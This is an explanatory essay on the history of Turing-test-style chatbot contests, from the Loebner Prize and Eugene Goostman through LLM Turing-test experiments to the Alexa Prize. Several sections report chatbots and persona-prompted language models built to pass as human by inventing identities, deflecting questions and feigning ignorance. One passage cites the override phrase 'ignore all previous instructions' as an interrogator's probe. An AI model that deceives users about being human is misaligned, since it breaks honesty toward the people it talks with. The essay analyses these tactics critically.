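Suzette's persona also helped explain its mistakes. According to Bloomfield Knoble's summary of a New Scientist report on the contest, Wilcox said Suzette was "targeted to 'be human'" and not to accept being a chatbot. It steered conversations toward subjects it knew about. The Wilcoxes had first made Suzette a technician on Mars and then an art student in Hawaii, whose memories someone had implanted in a clone. The memories were breaking down, which explained why it couldn't answer some questions. When one visitor to the public version pointed out that it had just claimed to come from Calais, Suzette replied that nobody could trust what it said because it had multiple personality disorder.

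Another program, Chip, took the opposite approach and fared badly. In *My Loebner Prize Contest 2009 Reflections*, its designer describes advertising its abilities to the judges with a huge list of sample sentences, calls the result a "bloodbath" and blames lack of experience. Such a list helps someone who wants to use a program, but it also lets a judge identify the machine immediately.

### Did judges reward rudeness?

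Several entrants made their programs rude, at least one of them because rudeness had helped a human contestant. Charles Platt, one of the humans in the 1994 contest, finished first overall. He wrote in Wired that he did so because he had shown emotions rather than simply answering questions, and said he had been obnoxious, irritable and openly rude. Hutchens read the article and took it as a clue that a program should have human emotions.

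HeX is accordingly brusque in the sample conversation that Hutchens printed. When the user said they felt great, HeX replied that this was the user's business. When asked what it did for a living, it said that it knew but refused to tell. Both replies reuse words from the user's sentence, so HeX could produce them without understanding it. A polite program that couldn't answer would have had to apologize or change the subject, but rudeness gave HeX an excuse not to answer, much as whimsy had for Weintraub's program.

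Weintraub's own program was cruder in 1995. It opened one conversation by calling the judge cute and suggesting that they get together later. When the judge called it a sexist pig, it printed the word "sex" eight times, followed by a line saying it had got that out of its system. The judge, apparently taking this for the work of someone they knew, replied "Daniel, I know it is you" and reminded Daniel to try to fool the judge. The judge may have been joking, and the program soon went back to irrelevant sayings. Still, the exchange shows how shocking output could briefly seem human, because people expected a machine to be dull and correct.

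Whalen's cleaner swore at a judge in the same contest and lost to Weintraub, so rudeness was not enough to win. It doesn't seem to have been necessary either, since Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won five times between 2013 and 2019 and its answers in the 2018 screening test are mostly friendly, with occasional mild sarcasm. When wished a good afternoon, it expressed surprise and said it was morning where it was.

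Three winners used rude, sexual or angry replies, but little evidence shows that judges rewarded those replies. The strongest evidence is the judge who chose Suzette, but that judge was also comparing it with a confusing human. Platt's first place is weaker evidence, because Platt was human and could presumably have convinced the judges while being polite. No organizer tested two versions of a program that differed only in politeness.

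### Twenty questions for a place in the final

To choose finalists, the organizers asked every entry a fixed list of questions. Some tested simple knowledge, such as what a hammer is for, or whether a train or a plane is faster. The 2010 list asked whether a grape or a grapefruit is larger, and included questions that required a program to remember someone mentioned earlier. Such questions are hard to answer with jokes. Suzette scored 11 points in that round, ahead of its nearest competitor with 7.5, and Wilcox credited Suzette's design and data for the lead.

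However, the marking could be generous to programs that gave no information. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records how eleven programs answered twenty questions, each worth up to two marks.

| Question | Program | Answer | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old are you? | Tutor | It is impolite to ask | 2 |
| Who said "I have a dream"? | Tutor | Not sure who | 2 |
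| Who said "I have a dream"? | Momo | Does not know who | 1 |
| Do you have any legs? | Mitsuku | Yes, two | 2 |
| Do you have any legs? | Arckon | No, because it is a program | 2 |
| What is the third angle of a triangle with angles of 90 and 30 degrees? | Tutor | Praise for the question | 0 |
| The same triangle | Momo | "shut up" | 0 |

Tutor came first with 27 points, two more than Mitsuku. It earned eight of those points by politely declining to give its age, name a speaker, recommend a film or say where to look for love. These replies suited a contest in human likeness because a person might well give them, but the scores did not show whether a program had selected a tactful reply or had no other reply available.

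Two of the questions were Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to when only knowledge of the world can settle it. In one, somebody had to go to the toilet during a film "because it was too long", and the program had to say what was too long. Momo answered both correctly, possibly by luck, and came eighth. Tutor refused to answer either.

Polite evasions of the triangle question scored zero, just as "shut up" did, so that score doesn't prove that the marker punished rudeness. None of the eleven programs gave the correct answer, 60 degrees, but eight correctly counted the letters in "abracadabra". Both tasks are easy to program, so the difference probably comes from what entrants had prepared for. Letter counting is a well-known trap for chatbots, and a small routine can handle it without helping the program answer other questions about numbers.

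The screening and the final also rewarded different behavior. An exact letter count earned full marks in the screening, but giving one instantly might suggest a machine to a judge in the final. Arckon lost no points in the screening for admitting that it was a program, but the same admission would have identified it as a machine in the final. Mitsuku mixed the two approaches. It counted the letters correctly, but it also feigned a human body and a human failing, claiming to have two legs and saying that it spoke to so many people that it might have forgotten the questioner.

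Arckon missed the final by one point. In *Turing Test 2017 results* (2017), its designer had complained about the previous year's questions. When asked for its opinion of Donald Trump, Arckon had weighed a dozen facts its designer had supplied and picked those it rated most important. It then rejected the next question, "Anything else?", because the question had no verb. The designer thought the contest should choose between a list of random questions and a conversation. Arckon did fail here, since people often use such fragments. But the questions jumped between subjects, which gave a program that followed a conversation well few chances to show it.

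The questions may also have discouraged some people from entering. In the 2019 forum discussion, one builder wrote that they had stopped taking part because their program was bad at the twenty questions. The builder thought that programs did better if their creators had taught them accurate answers. Garner went further and said that the screening and the choice of experts and journalists as judges had ruined the later contests.

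### What else the entrants built

Loebner predicted in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his prize would prove useful, "perhaps in very unexpected ways". The best example is ChatScript, the open-source language and software behind the Wilcoxes' programs. A ChatScript author can define a group of words that mean "like" and another for kinds of meat, then write one rule that covers every combination, whereas ELIZA treated "hate" and "admire" alike. The author can also exclude "not", so the program doesn't thank a user for saying "I do not love you". ChatScript keeps track of earlier topics and can return to them. It also analyzes the program's own replies to work out what a later "it" refers to. The Wilcoxes acknowledged that ChatScript does not understand meaning in general, but it can recognize many particular meanings.

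The Wilcoxes used the technology for English lessons in Japan and for Angela, a talking cat in a phone app. The differences between Suzette and Angela suggest how their design changed when they were making a product. Suzette had about 320 topics, most with only four to ten prepared remarks. If it had no proper answer, it chose at random between a stalling remark, a joke and a new remark of its own. Angela had only 100 topics, but 26 had more than 30 remarks each, and it had over 1,500 specific answers to "why". It did not tell one-line jokes, and it never became moody or paranoid, which the Wilcoxes considered inappropriate for the app.

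The designers had also gained two years of experience, so the new purpose can't explain every difference. Angela still took second place in the contest, which Suzette and its successor, Rosette, had won earlier. It also still used deflection. Stalling remarks made up 18 percent of its rules because test users disliked it when the program ignored what they had said. An evasive reply can serve a user who knows that the cat is a machine, so deflection would have survived without a contest that rewarded deception.

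Avatar Reality, the company behind Blue Mars, spent a quarter of a million dollars on the Wilcoxes' chatbot technology. The prize did not pay for these tools, and the Wilcoxes wrote that winning had done nothing for them commercially. Their experience suggests that serious engineering could win, but that the contest mainly publicized work others had funded.

### A public vote and the end of the prize

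In *Who's there?*, one of the contest's judges reported that AISB, a British artificial intelligence society, would take over the prize from 2014 and hold it permanently at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked during the war. The contest stayed there for only five years. Mitsuku won the last three contests held there, the first of them easily. VentureBeat's *Mitsuku chatbot wins most humanlike A.I. Loebner Prize again* gives its score as 1.25, where 1 was the best possible, against 2.25 for the runner-up.

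Loebner died in 2016. In 2019 the organizer announced on the forum that the traditional format was unsustainable. Bletchley Park attracted too little public attention to bring in the sponsors whose money the contest now needed. Entrants had complained about the technical requirements, and the organizer was tired of "a recurring meeting of the same few entrants and technologies". The organizer planned to replace the competitive rounds with an exhibition, admit chatbots that performed only one task, and let a panel award prizes. Visitors voted instead, knowing that every exhibit was a program and that there were no hidden humans to find.

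AISB (2019) counted 17 chatbots and more than 300 visitors at the four-day event in Swansea. The previous year's screening test had eleven chatbots. Dropping the screening and widening the entry rules probably helped attract more builders. Mitsuku won again, both as the most humanlike chatbot and as the best overall. Expert judges had already ranked it first three years in a row, so its win is weak evidence of what a public vote favors. Entrants also had only a few months to adapt, and no second vote was held in which the effects could have appeared.

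The contest stopped after 2019 with the grand prize unclaimed, though Loebner had imagined it ending with a winner. In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, offered $100 to anyone who could stop the contest. According to Hutchens, Loebner answered that the winner of the grand prize would stop it, and that Minsky was therefore a co-sponsor.

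## Turing tests with a pass mark, 2014 to 2026

To win the Loebner Prize, a program only had to beat the other entrants, however poor they all were. Some organizers set a pass mark instead. A program passes if it deceives a fixed share of the judges, so several programs can pass, or none.

Test conditions matter more under a pass mark than in a ranked contest. Shorter conversations or more trusting judges help every program, which may leave a ranking unchanged but can turn a failure into a pass. Under a pass mark, it also does not matter how badly a program does with the judges it fails to deceive. If the mark is 30 percent, a builder can succeed with a character that two-thirds of the judges find absurd. The median ranking used in the first Loebner contest had a similar effect, but a program still needed good ranks from about half of the judges.

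### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The best-known test of this kind took place at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. A program passed if judges mistook it for a human more than 30 percent of the time in five-minute typed conversations, according to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). Thirty judges and five programs took part. The organizers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* puts the number of hidden humans at 30. Each judge made five comparisons, typing to a human and a program in parallel each time, for a total of 150 comparisons, 30 per program. The judges could talk about anything.

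A program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of the 30 judges, or 33 percent, that it was human, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. Passing required more than 30 percent, so the program would have failed if it had convinced one fewer judge. It had fooled 29 percent at an event at Bletchley Park two years earlier.

Thirty verdicts are too few to separate those two results. A score of 10 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 51 percent. The organizers also tested five programs. If each would fool a quarter of judges in the long run, the chance that at least one would fool 10 or more out of 30 is about two in three.

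Eugene played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, who created the program with Eugene Demchenko and others, said the main idea was that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". His nationality was a second excuse, because a judge could blame strange grammar or a misunderstood question on his English. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported critics' complaints that the character masked odd responses. Shieber had called this device PARRY's finesse.

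Soon after the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson chatted with a public version of the program and published the conversation on his blog. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Eugene replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. The persona excused some failures, but a real 13-year-old would know this answer in any language. The program also relied on changing the subject, and judges had little time to insist on an answer because they had only five minutes to split between two conversations.

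Veselov dated this character to 2001, so the pass mark did not produce it. He said that the main improvement for 2014 was to the software that managed the conversation. As with Joseph Weintraub's jokes in 1991, the scoring rule rewarded a design that already existed. Nobody tested the same program posing as an adult native speaker, so it is impossible to say how many of the ten judges the persona convinced.

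### Where the 30 percent came from

The organizers took their pass mark from Turing's forecast for about the year 2000, which implies that interrogators would be wrong at least 30 percent of the time. But Turing was predicting how well computers would do by then, not setting a standard they had to meet. When a judge compares one human with one program, guessing would be wrong half the time, so judges who recognize the program in 20 cases out of 30 are doing better than chance.

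Asked in a 1952 BBC radio discussion when a machine would stand a chance in a match with no questions barred, Turing said it would take at least 100 years. This is easier to reconcile with his earlier forecast if he regarded fooling 30 percent of interrogators as progress rather than success.

In the university's announcement, Kevin Warwick, one of the organizers, anticipated a different objection, that programs had passed the test before. He replied that this event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any other, that an independent adjudicator had checked it, and that nobody had set the topics in advance. These were real improvements on the first Loebner contest, but they don't justify the 30 percent pass mark. In the organizers' favor, Turing's paper offers no other percentage that could serve as one. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene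 Goostman' passed Turing Test* quotes a professor of computing who rejected the claim that the program had passed. The organizers were later more guarded. In a question-and-answer article on the Cambridge Blog, their answer about what the 2014 event had achieved begins "No, not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

They were also inconsistent about what counted as fooling a judge. The announcement credited Eugene with convincing judges that it was human. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) discuss transcripts from the event in which the judge was "fooled", by which they mean that the judge could not say for certain which partner was the machine. A judge who is unsure has not been convinced, and with a margin of one verdict, that difference could decide whether a program passes.

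### Does a capable program still need a persona?

Eugene's persona excused the program's limitations. Large language models can discuss almost any subject in fluent English, so they should have less need of such excuses. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested whether a persona helps them anyway. They ran an experiment rather than a contest, writing the programs' instructions themselves and registering their hypotheses in advance.

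An interrogator used a split screen to exchange typed messages with two "witnesses", a person and a program, for up to five minutes, and then had to pick the person. The human witnesses were trying to be chosen, whereas the organizers in London had asked the hidden humans to be themselves. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which typically lasted about four minutes and eight messages.

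Before the conversation, each language model received written instructions, called a prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied recent news and other facts that the participants would know. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had chosen this character after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study.

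The table shows how often, in percent, interrogators picked the program as the human.

| Program | Persona prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
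| GPT-5 | Yes | – | – | – | 59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Both conditions used the same model, and people were randomly assigned to a version. This controlled comparison, which the older contests never made, shows that a persona can raise a program's score, but not which part of the persona raised it. Slang may have helped because people don't expect it from an AI, and introversion may have helped because an introvert can give short answers without seeming evasive.

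The persona also worked differently from Eugene's. Eugene's age had excused real ignorance, whereas a language model had to hide what it knew, as Turing's imaginary machine did when it got a sum wrong. Interrogators were most often right when their reasons concerned how a witness handled questions or what the witness didn't know. One judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something "that any AI should know". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by displaying knowledge.

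The basic prompt had already told the models to seem human, but they did not act less capable on their own. Bergen described them as able to appear humanlike but less able to figure out what that would take. Most of the strategy in this experiment therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt, much as Eugene's had come from Veselov's team.

### How interrogators decided

Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, so few tested intelligence the way Turing had imagined. The most accurate were those who typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a command like "ignore all previous instructions." Jones and Bergen caution that they may just have been more skillful interrogators. Still, Weintraub had recommended gibberish for exposing his own program.

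Deflection also gave some programs away. Reasons such as "Witness B always asks question back" tended to accompany correct verdicts. Counter-questions had helped programs that couldn't answer, but they look suspicious when a person in the next window simply answers.

Interrogators chose ELIZA about as often as GPT-4o without a persona. Some said they chose it because it seemed sarcastic, or because they thought an AI would not be so rude. These comments are better evidence that rudeness can seem human than anything from the Loebner Prize, because they give the interrogators' reasons. They don't show how much rudeness adds to a score, since ELIZA differs from GPT-4o in almost every other respect. ELIZA's 27 percent among the online workers also shows how low the 2014 pass mark was.

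### What counts as a pass

Jones and Bergen used 50 percent as their standard, the rate at which interrogators would pick the program if they were guessing. A program passed if its score was not significantly below that. This is a much higher standard than 30 percent, but a small sample makes it easier to pass. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 42 percent with the online workers, and 76 games were too few to rule out a true rate of 50 percent. The same score over several hundred games would have been a clear failure.

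Two of the experiment's results reduce this problem. ELIZA scored significantly below 50 percent in both groups, so the interrogators weren't all guessing. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored significantly above 50 percent in both, which a lack of data can't explain.

A score of 73 percent is odd because a perfect imitation of a person should be chosen half the time. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. A program can fit the interrogator's idea of a human better than a real person does. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

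*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) had reported an earlier experiment in which interrogators questioned one witness at a time and judged GPT-4, when given a persona, to be human 54 percent of the time. That format is easier for programs because an interrogator who trusts everybody will pass every program, whereas a program compared side by side with a person has to seem more human than that person.

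Five minutes may also favor the program, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and 15-minute games, which had almost three times as many messages. Llama 3.1 scored 56 percent, down from 65 percent among online workers in the shorter test, although chance could account for the drop. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they tested GPT-5 instead, only with the persona prompt. It scored 59 percent, but the result doesn't show whether it needed the prompt.

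### Readers and questioners

In October 2026, Nature Human Behaviour published a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, word association and naming the objects in a picture. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges decided whether the answers came from a human or a machine.

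In most of these tests the judges read finished material and asked no questions. In the conversation task they recognized humans as human 66 percent of the time and machines as machines 47 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues average the two figures to get a measure they call imitation detectability:

detectability = ½ × (share of humans recognized + share of machines recognized)

A perfect imitator would score 0.5, and one that judges always recognize would score 1. The result for conversation was 0.57. Judges mistook machines for humans 53 percent of the time, which would beat both the 30 percent mark and a 50 percent one. But they judged actual humans to be human more often than that, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. A pass mark can miss this difference, because how often machines deceive judges means little without knowing how often judges recognize people as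 human.

The judges did far better when they could ask questions. In a live version, each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and identified both correctly every time. One of several explanations Zhang and colleagues offer is that the model sometimes revealed that it was an AI when it declined an unsafe or personal question. They then tried Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled, and the judges began to make mistakes. The model and the safeguards changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But a program that reveals it is an AI when it refuses a question loses points if the score depends on passing for human.

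Results also depend on who or what is judging. Human readers found BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, the hardest program to recognize as a machine. They mistook its conversations with other machines for human ones slightly more often than they correctly identified real conversations between people. But it was the easiest program to recognize for simple statistical classifiers, which were trained on many labeled examples and classified one sentence at a time. So BlenderBot's sentences were not especially close to human ones, even though people thought they were.

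For one task, image captioning, the study also compared how well models passed for human with how they scored on ordinary quality measures, and found that the two barely matched. The model GIT outscored BLIP on a standard quality measure, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Builders who optimized for one of these scores could not count on improving the other.

### Questions that leave no room for pretense

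Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected that a program can pass a Turing test only by inventing a false identity or evading questions about itself. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed replacing the conversation with multiple-choice questions about what a pronoun refers to. They named these questions after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.

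In the best-known Winograd schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program has to say which object "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is identical in both versions, so answering correctly apparently requires some knowledge of objects and containers.

Deflection earns no credit in this format, because a joke, a counter-question or an excuse about being young is not one of the two answers. Random guessing gets half the questions right, so a program has to do much better than that. Levesque and colleagues also wanted to exclude questions that a program could answer from word associations alone. One example they gave was a question about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, which a program could answer just by knowing that pills don't get pregnant.

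A competition based on the idea took place in New York in 2016, and the software company Nuance offered a $25,000 prize. Entrants had to score about 90 percent to pass the first round. The best entrant scored 58 percent, and nobody won the prize.

Within a few years, language models overcame the Winograd Schema Challenge in a way its inventors had not intended. A program can replace the pronoun with each candidate and use a language model to calculate which of the two sentences is more probable. In 2018, this method did modestly better than guessing. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) then introduced about 44,000 similar problems, and a model trained on them correctly answered 90 percent of a standard set of 273 Winograd schemas, close to human performance.

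Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued in 2012 that anything able to answer a series of Winograd schema questions was very probably thinking. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which Davis and Morgenstern wrote with other researchers, concluded that language models' success on the test did not show that they had common sense. The format prevented evasion, but a score on pronouns was still a proxy for general reasoning, and training on thousands of practice questions could raise the score without improving reasoning to match.

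Shieber's response concerned the prize more than the questions. In *Principles for Designing an AI Competition* (2016), he drew lessons from successful past prizes. He concluded that organizers should hold a contest only when there are plausible entrants, keep some freedom over what they reward, and open the results to inspection. They should also set an absolute standard, so that beating weak rivals isn't enough. As in 1994, Shieber thought the Turing test was much too hard for a prize, though he still considered it a sound criterion for attributing intelligence to a machine.

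The Royal Society event shows that an absolute pass mark is not enough if it is too low. The organizers made a distant goal reachable by letting a program pass even if most judges recognized it as a machine. The Winograd competition followed Shieber's advice more closely, since it set a demanding mark and withheld the prize when nobody reached it.

Jones and Bergen's results weaken Shieber's objection that the test is too hard, at least for short conversations with ordinary people. Levesque's objection still applies to the test, which Jones called "a game about lying for the models", because the models that passed were playing a fictional young person.

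## The Alexa Prize in 2017 and 2018

In September 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million contest for universities in which its customers would do most of the judging. From May 2017, anyone who said "let's chat" to Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, reached one of fifteen socialbots at random. Users could leave by saying "stop".

### Stars instead of guesses

Amazon was not interested in whether users could detect the machine. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives two more reasons for rejecting the Turing test. First, a program that can draw on far more knowledge than any person doesn't need to talk like a person. Second, if replies only have to seem plausible, builders can avoid the harder problems by writing replies that contain little information. This second criticism fits much of the Loebner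 Prize's history.

Amazon instead asked customers to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt "about speaking with this socialbot again". They answered aloud, and so many gave ratings like "three and a half" that Amazon began to accept fractions. Customers decided for themselves what made a conversation worth repeating. Venkatesh and colleagues also recruited more than 2,000 users to rate conversations specifically for engagement, and these users gave an average of 2.4 stars, compared with about 3 from customers in general. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that users give lower ratings when they are looking closely for something interesting. However, the recruits may have been stricter to begin with.

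In *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018) add a minimum rating of 4 out of 5 to the grand challenge of a 20-minute conversation. A socialbot that merely dragged a conversation out would therefore fail.

For the 2017 semifinals, Amazon stopped sending more customers to higher-rated socialbots and gave each socialbot an equal share. It chose two of the three finalists solely by average customer rating. It picked the third itself, after more than a thousand employees had volunteered as judges and senior scientists had reviewed the teams' technical papers. Ram and colleagues report that the employees' ratings were about 20 percent lower than the public's but ranked the socialbots in nearly the same order.

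The finals used a different rule, which Fang (2019) describes from the 2017 winning team's perspective in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*. Three people each held two conversations with every finalist while three judges listened. Each judge gave a rating from one to five and had a stop button, and the person talking had instructions to keep going until two judges had pressed theirs. The length of a conversation was therefore the middle one of the three judges' stopping times. If the judges were willing to listen for 6, 9 and 15 minutes, the conversation lasted 9 minutes, and a more patient third judge would not have lengthened it.

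In the finals, the length of a conversation measured the judges' patience, because they decided when it ended and the person talking had no say. The winner, Sounding Board, averaged 10 minutes and 22 seconds, with a rating of 3.17. Customers at home could leave whenever they wanted. Half of their conversations with the finalists lasted less than two minutes, and one in ten lasted more than about eight.

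The 2018 finals kept the format but used more judges and more people to talk to the socialbots. The winner, Gunrock, scored 3.1 and averaged 9 minutes and 59 seconds, slightly less than Sounding Board on both measures, but the judges were different, so the results are not directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Amazon updated Sounding Board's data and sent it some customers during the 2018 finals period. All three new finalists got higher ratings than the old winner, the best of them by more than 5 percent. Both winners were still far from meeting the grand challenge, lasting only about half the required time and scoring almost a full star too low.

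### Sounding Board

Sounding Board came from the University of Washington. Fang calls its design "user-centric" and "content-driven". Users chose the topic and could change it at any time, and the program kept the conversation going by telling them something interesting about it. Every day it collected new material from the web, removed items that were inappropriate or unsuitable for speech, and linked the rest to the topics they mentioned. The program could follow these links from one item to another on the same topic or a related one, so it had a relevant remark ready even if the user's last reply gave it little to respond to.

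Small programs called miniskills each handled one kind of activity, and a master program switched between them. The team also wrote its own classifier for users' reactions because most available tools came from other fields, such as movie reviews and social media.

This design suited the scoring rule. A surprising fact may please a customer who wants a few minutes of entertainment, though it does little to persuade a suspicious judge that a program is human. Besides winning, Fang wanted socialbots to become a way for people to get news and other online material by voice.

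Early in the contest, the team found that trivia from Reddit's "Today I Learned" forum worked well in conversation. Other teams later adopted similar material.

### Games, quizzes and a new rule

Besides conversation, SlugBot, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, offered a version of the quiz show Jeopardy, adventure stories that the user and the program made up together, and quizzes that told users which Harry Potter house they belonged to (Bowden, Wu and colleagues, *Slugbot*, 2018). It could also tell a user a fact, ask "Want to hear another?" and continue until the user changed the subject. This loop needed only a small stock of facts and almost no understanding of the user.

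SlugBot's conversations averaged 3.1 stars overall, but those that included a game called Fast Money averaged 3.96, and those with a fact loop averaged 4.0. Users took almost 22 turns in the Fast Money game itself.

Bowden and colleagues took these figures as proof that activities improve the experience, but they had excluded users who opened a menu of activities and then did not take part. The remaining users had agreed to play, so they may already have been enjoying the conversation. Conversations with facts about two history topics averaged a perfect 5.0, which suggests that the ratings came from a few enthusiasts rather than that users in general liked history.

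Khatri and colleagues report that conversations suddenly became longer on two occasions in 2017, at the end of the semifinals and in the last week of September. Both times, teams had introduced games and quizzes "to obtain higher ratings and longer conversation". Amazon told the teams to remove these activities and did not permit them in 2018.

This is some of the clearest evidence from the early Alexa Prize that the score changed what teams built. The first increase came just as customer ratings were deciding who would reach the finals, and the organizers said the ratings were the motive. That is the organizers' account rather than the teams', and SlugBot's designers gave another reason, that strangers often use games and stories to break the ice. Customers were asked whether they would like to speak with the socialbot again, and a user who had enjoyed a quiz could honestly say yes, so Amazon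 needed a separate rule to keep the contest about conversation.

One team's games could also affect another team's users. The designers of the socialbot MILABOT wanted to avoid games and quizzes but noticed that many people asked it for stories. They suspected that users had picked up the habit from other socialbots, and added a component that told a short fable on request.

### What SlugBot's users disliked

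The 2018 version of SlugBot relied on stories and verbal games, such as riddles and "would you rather" questions. Bowden, Wu and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*, using more than 10,000 conversations from August 2018. The average rating was 3.09, but ones and fives were especially common.

| Conversations that included | Average rating | Average time in that activity |
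|---|---|---|
| Stories | 3.62 | 106 seconds |
| Games | 3.20 | 104 seconds |
| Chat about a topic | 3.12 | 102 seconds |
| Search results and factual answers | 3.01 | 45 seconds |

Telling stories also requires little understanding from the program, because the user only has to agree to hear the next part. SlugBot's stories included 50 dreams told from the point of view of an Echo speaker. Users knew they were talking to a machine, so a program could entertain them with a machine's persona. As in 2017, users partly chose their own activities, which may explain some of the differences in ratings.

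To find out why people gave such different ratings, the team asked 16 other people to talk with SlugBot for 20 to 30 minutes and then questioned them. Almost all complained that it controlled general conversation too much and did not let them contribute. One said that "the system had more control of the conversation than I did". But some welcomed the same control in jokes and riddles, where they knew what to say next. People also liked that SlugBot had opinions, and several thought its apologies made it seem more human, though others grew tired of them.

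Two conversations from the laboratory show the problem. In one, about dinosaurs, the user said "let's talk about ourselves". SlugBot couldn't interpret this and asked whether the user would rather face a T. rex or a Brontosaurus. In the other, a user asked about the most famous cello work of Pablo Casals, and the speech recognizer transcribed the cellist's name as "public songs". SlugBot replied that it loved all kinds of music and suggested talking more about music. After the user named Casals again and another cellist, SlugBot offered music trivia about Rihanna's part in the film *Battleship*.

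Bowden and colleagues present the music conversation as an example of how SlugBot could stay on topic without understanding the user, which is also a form of deflection. Joseph Weintraub's jokes had served the same purpose in the Loebner Prize, where they also helped to hide that the speaker was a machine. SlugBot didn't have to hide that, but it still needed something to say when it failed to understand. The team could not have learned from the star ratings alone that users found this controlling, because each rating covered a whole conversation and came without a reason.

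### Training MILABOT to choose its replies

The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms tried to learn directly from users' ratings. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes the institute's system, MILABOT, as a collection of 22 sub-programs that proposed replies. Some were neural networks that retrieved lines from Reddit, while others were versions of ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E., the three-time Loebner winner. A few replies always took priority, such as the answer to a question about the program's name. Otherwise, a component called the response ranker chose one of the proposed replies.

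The team trained this ranker in five ways. Some used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run. This should help the ranker choose a reply that leads to a better conversation over one that only gets a quick laugh.

Customers gave one rating per conversation, which doesn't show which replies deserved the credit. One definition of the reward spread the rating equally over the program's replies, but gave nothing to any reply that drew a negative comment. Two others used a model that predicted the customer's rating at each point in the conversation.

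A fourth source of reward did not come from customers at all. The team paid online workers to label individual replies from "very poor" to "excellent", and trained the ranker to predict these labels. The ranker then practiced in simulated conversations, built from recorded ones, with this reward for each reply:

reward = −2 × P(very poor) − P(poor) + P(good) + 2 × P(excellent)

Each P is the predicted probability that a worker would choose that label. A merely acceptable reply earned nothing.

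In the first live test, from July 29 to August 6, 2017, customers were randomly assigned to one of the five trained rankers or to a fixed rule. About 200 people rated each version. The conversation lengths include both sides' turns.

| How MILABOT chose its replies | Average rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: use a question-answering service if it had an answer, otherwise A.L.I.C.E. | 2.86 | 32 |
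| Trained on workers' labels | 2.80 | 35 |
| Trained on predicted customer ratings | 2.74 | 28 |
| Reinforcement learning on actual customer ratings | 2.86 | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted customer ratings | 2.84 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarded by predicted labels | 3.15 | 30 |

The ranker that did best on customers' ratings had not been trained on those ratings. It probably did best because the team had too few ratings to train on. The team had almost 200,000 labels for individual replies but only 4,340 rated conversations for its model of customer ratings. On a scale of one to five, that model's mean squared error was 0.96, hardly better than the 0.99 from always guessing the average. A single misunderstanding at the end could ruin the rating of a good conversation. Ratings also depended on the speech recognizer and the user's mood, so a ranker trained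 on the model's predictions learned mostly from noise.

The rewards also led to different behavior. The ranker trained on actual ratings strongly preferred A.L.I.C.E., whose replies were safe and generic. The ranker trained in simulation chose A.L.I.C.E. less often and made more use of facts, search results and readers' comments from the *Washington Post*. Its replies were more specific and stayed closer to what users had said. The two rankers were copies of one program that had been trained differently, so the comparison shows that the training signal can change a program's style even if no designer asks for the change. It doesn't show that every program trained on ratings would prefer safe replies, because with so little data another training run might have turned out differently.

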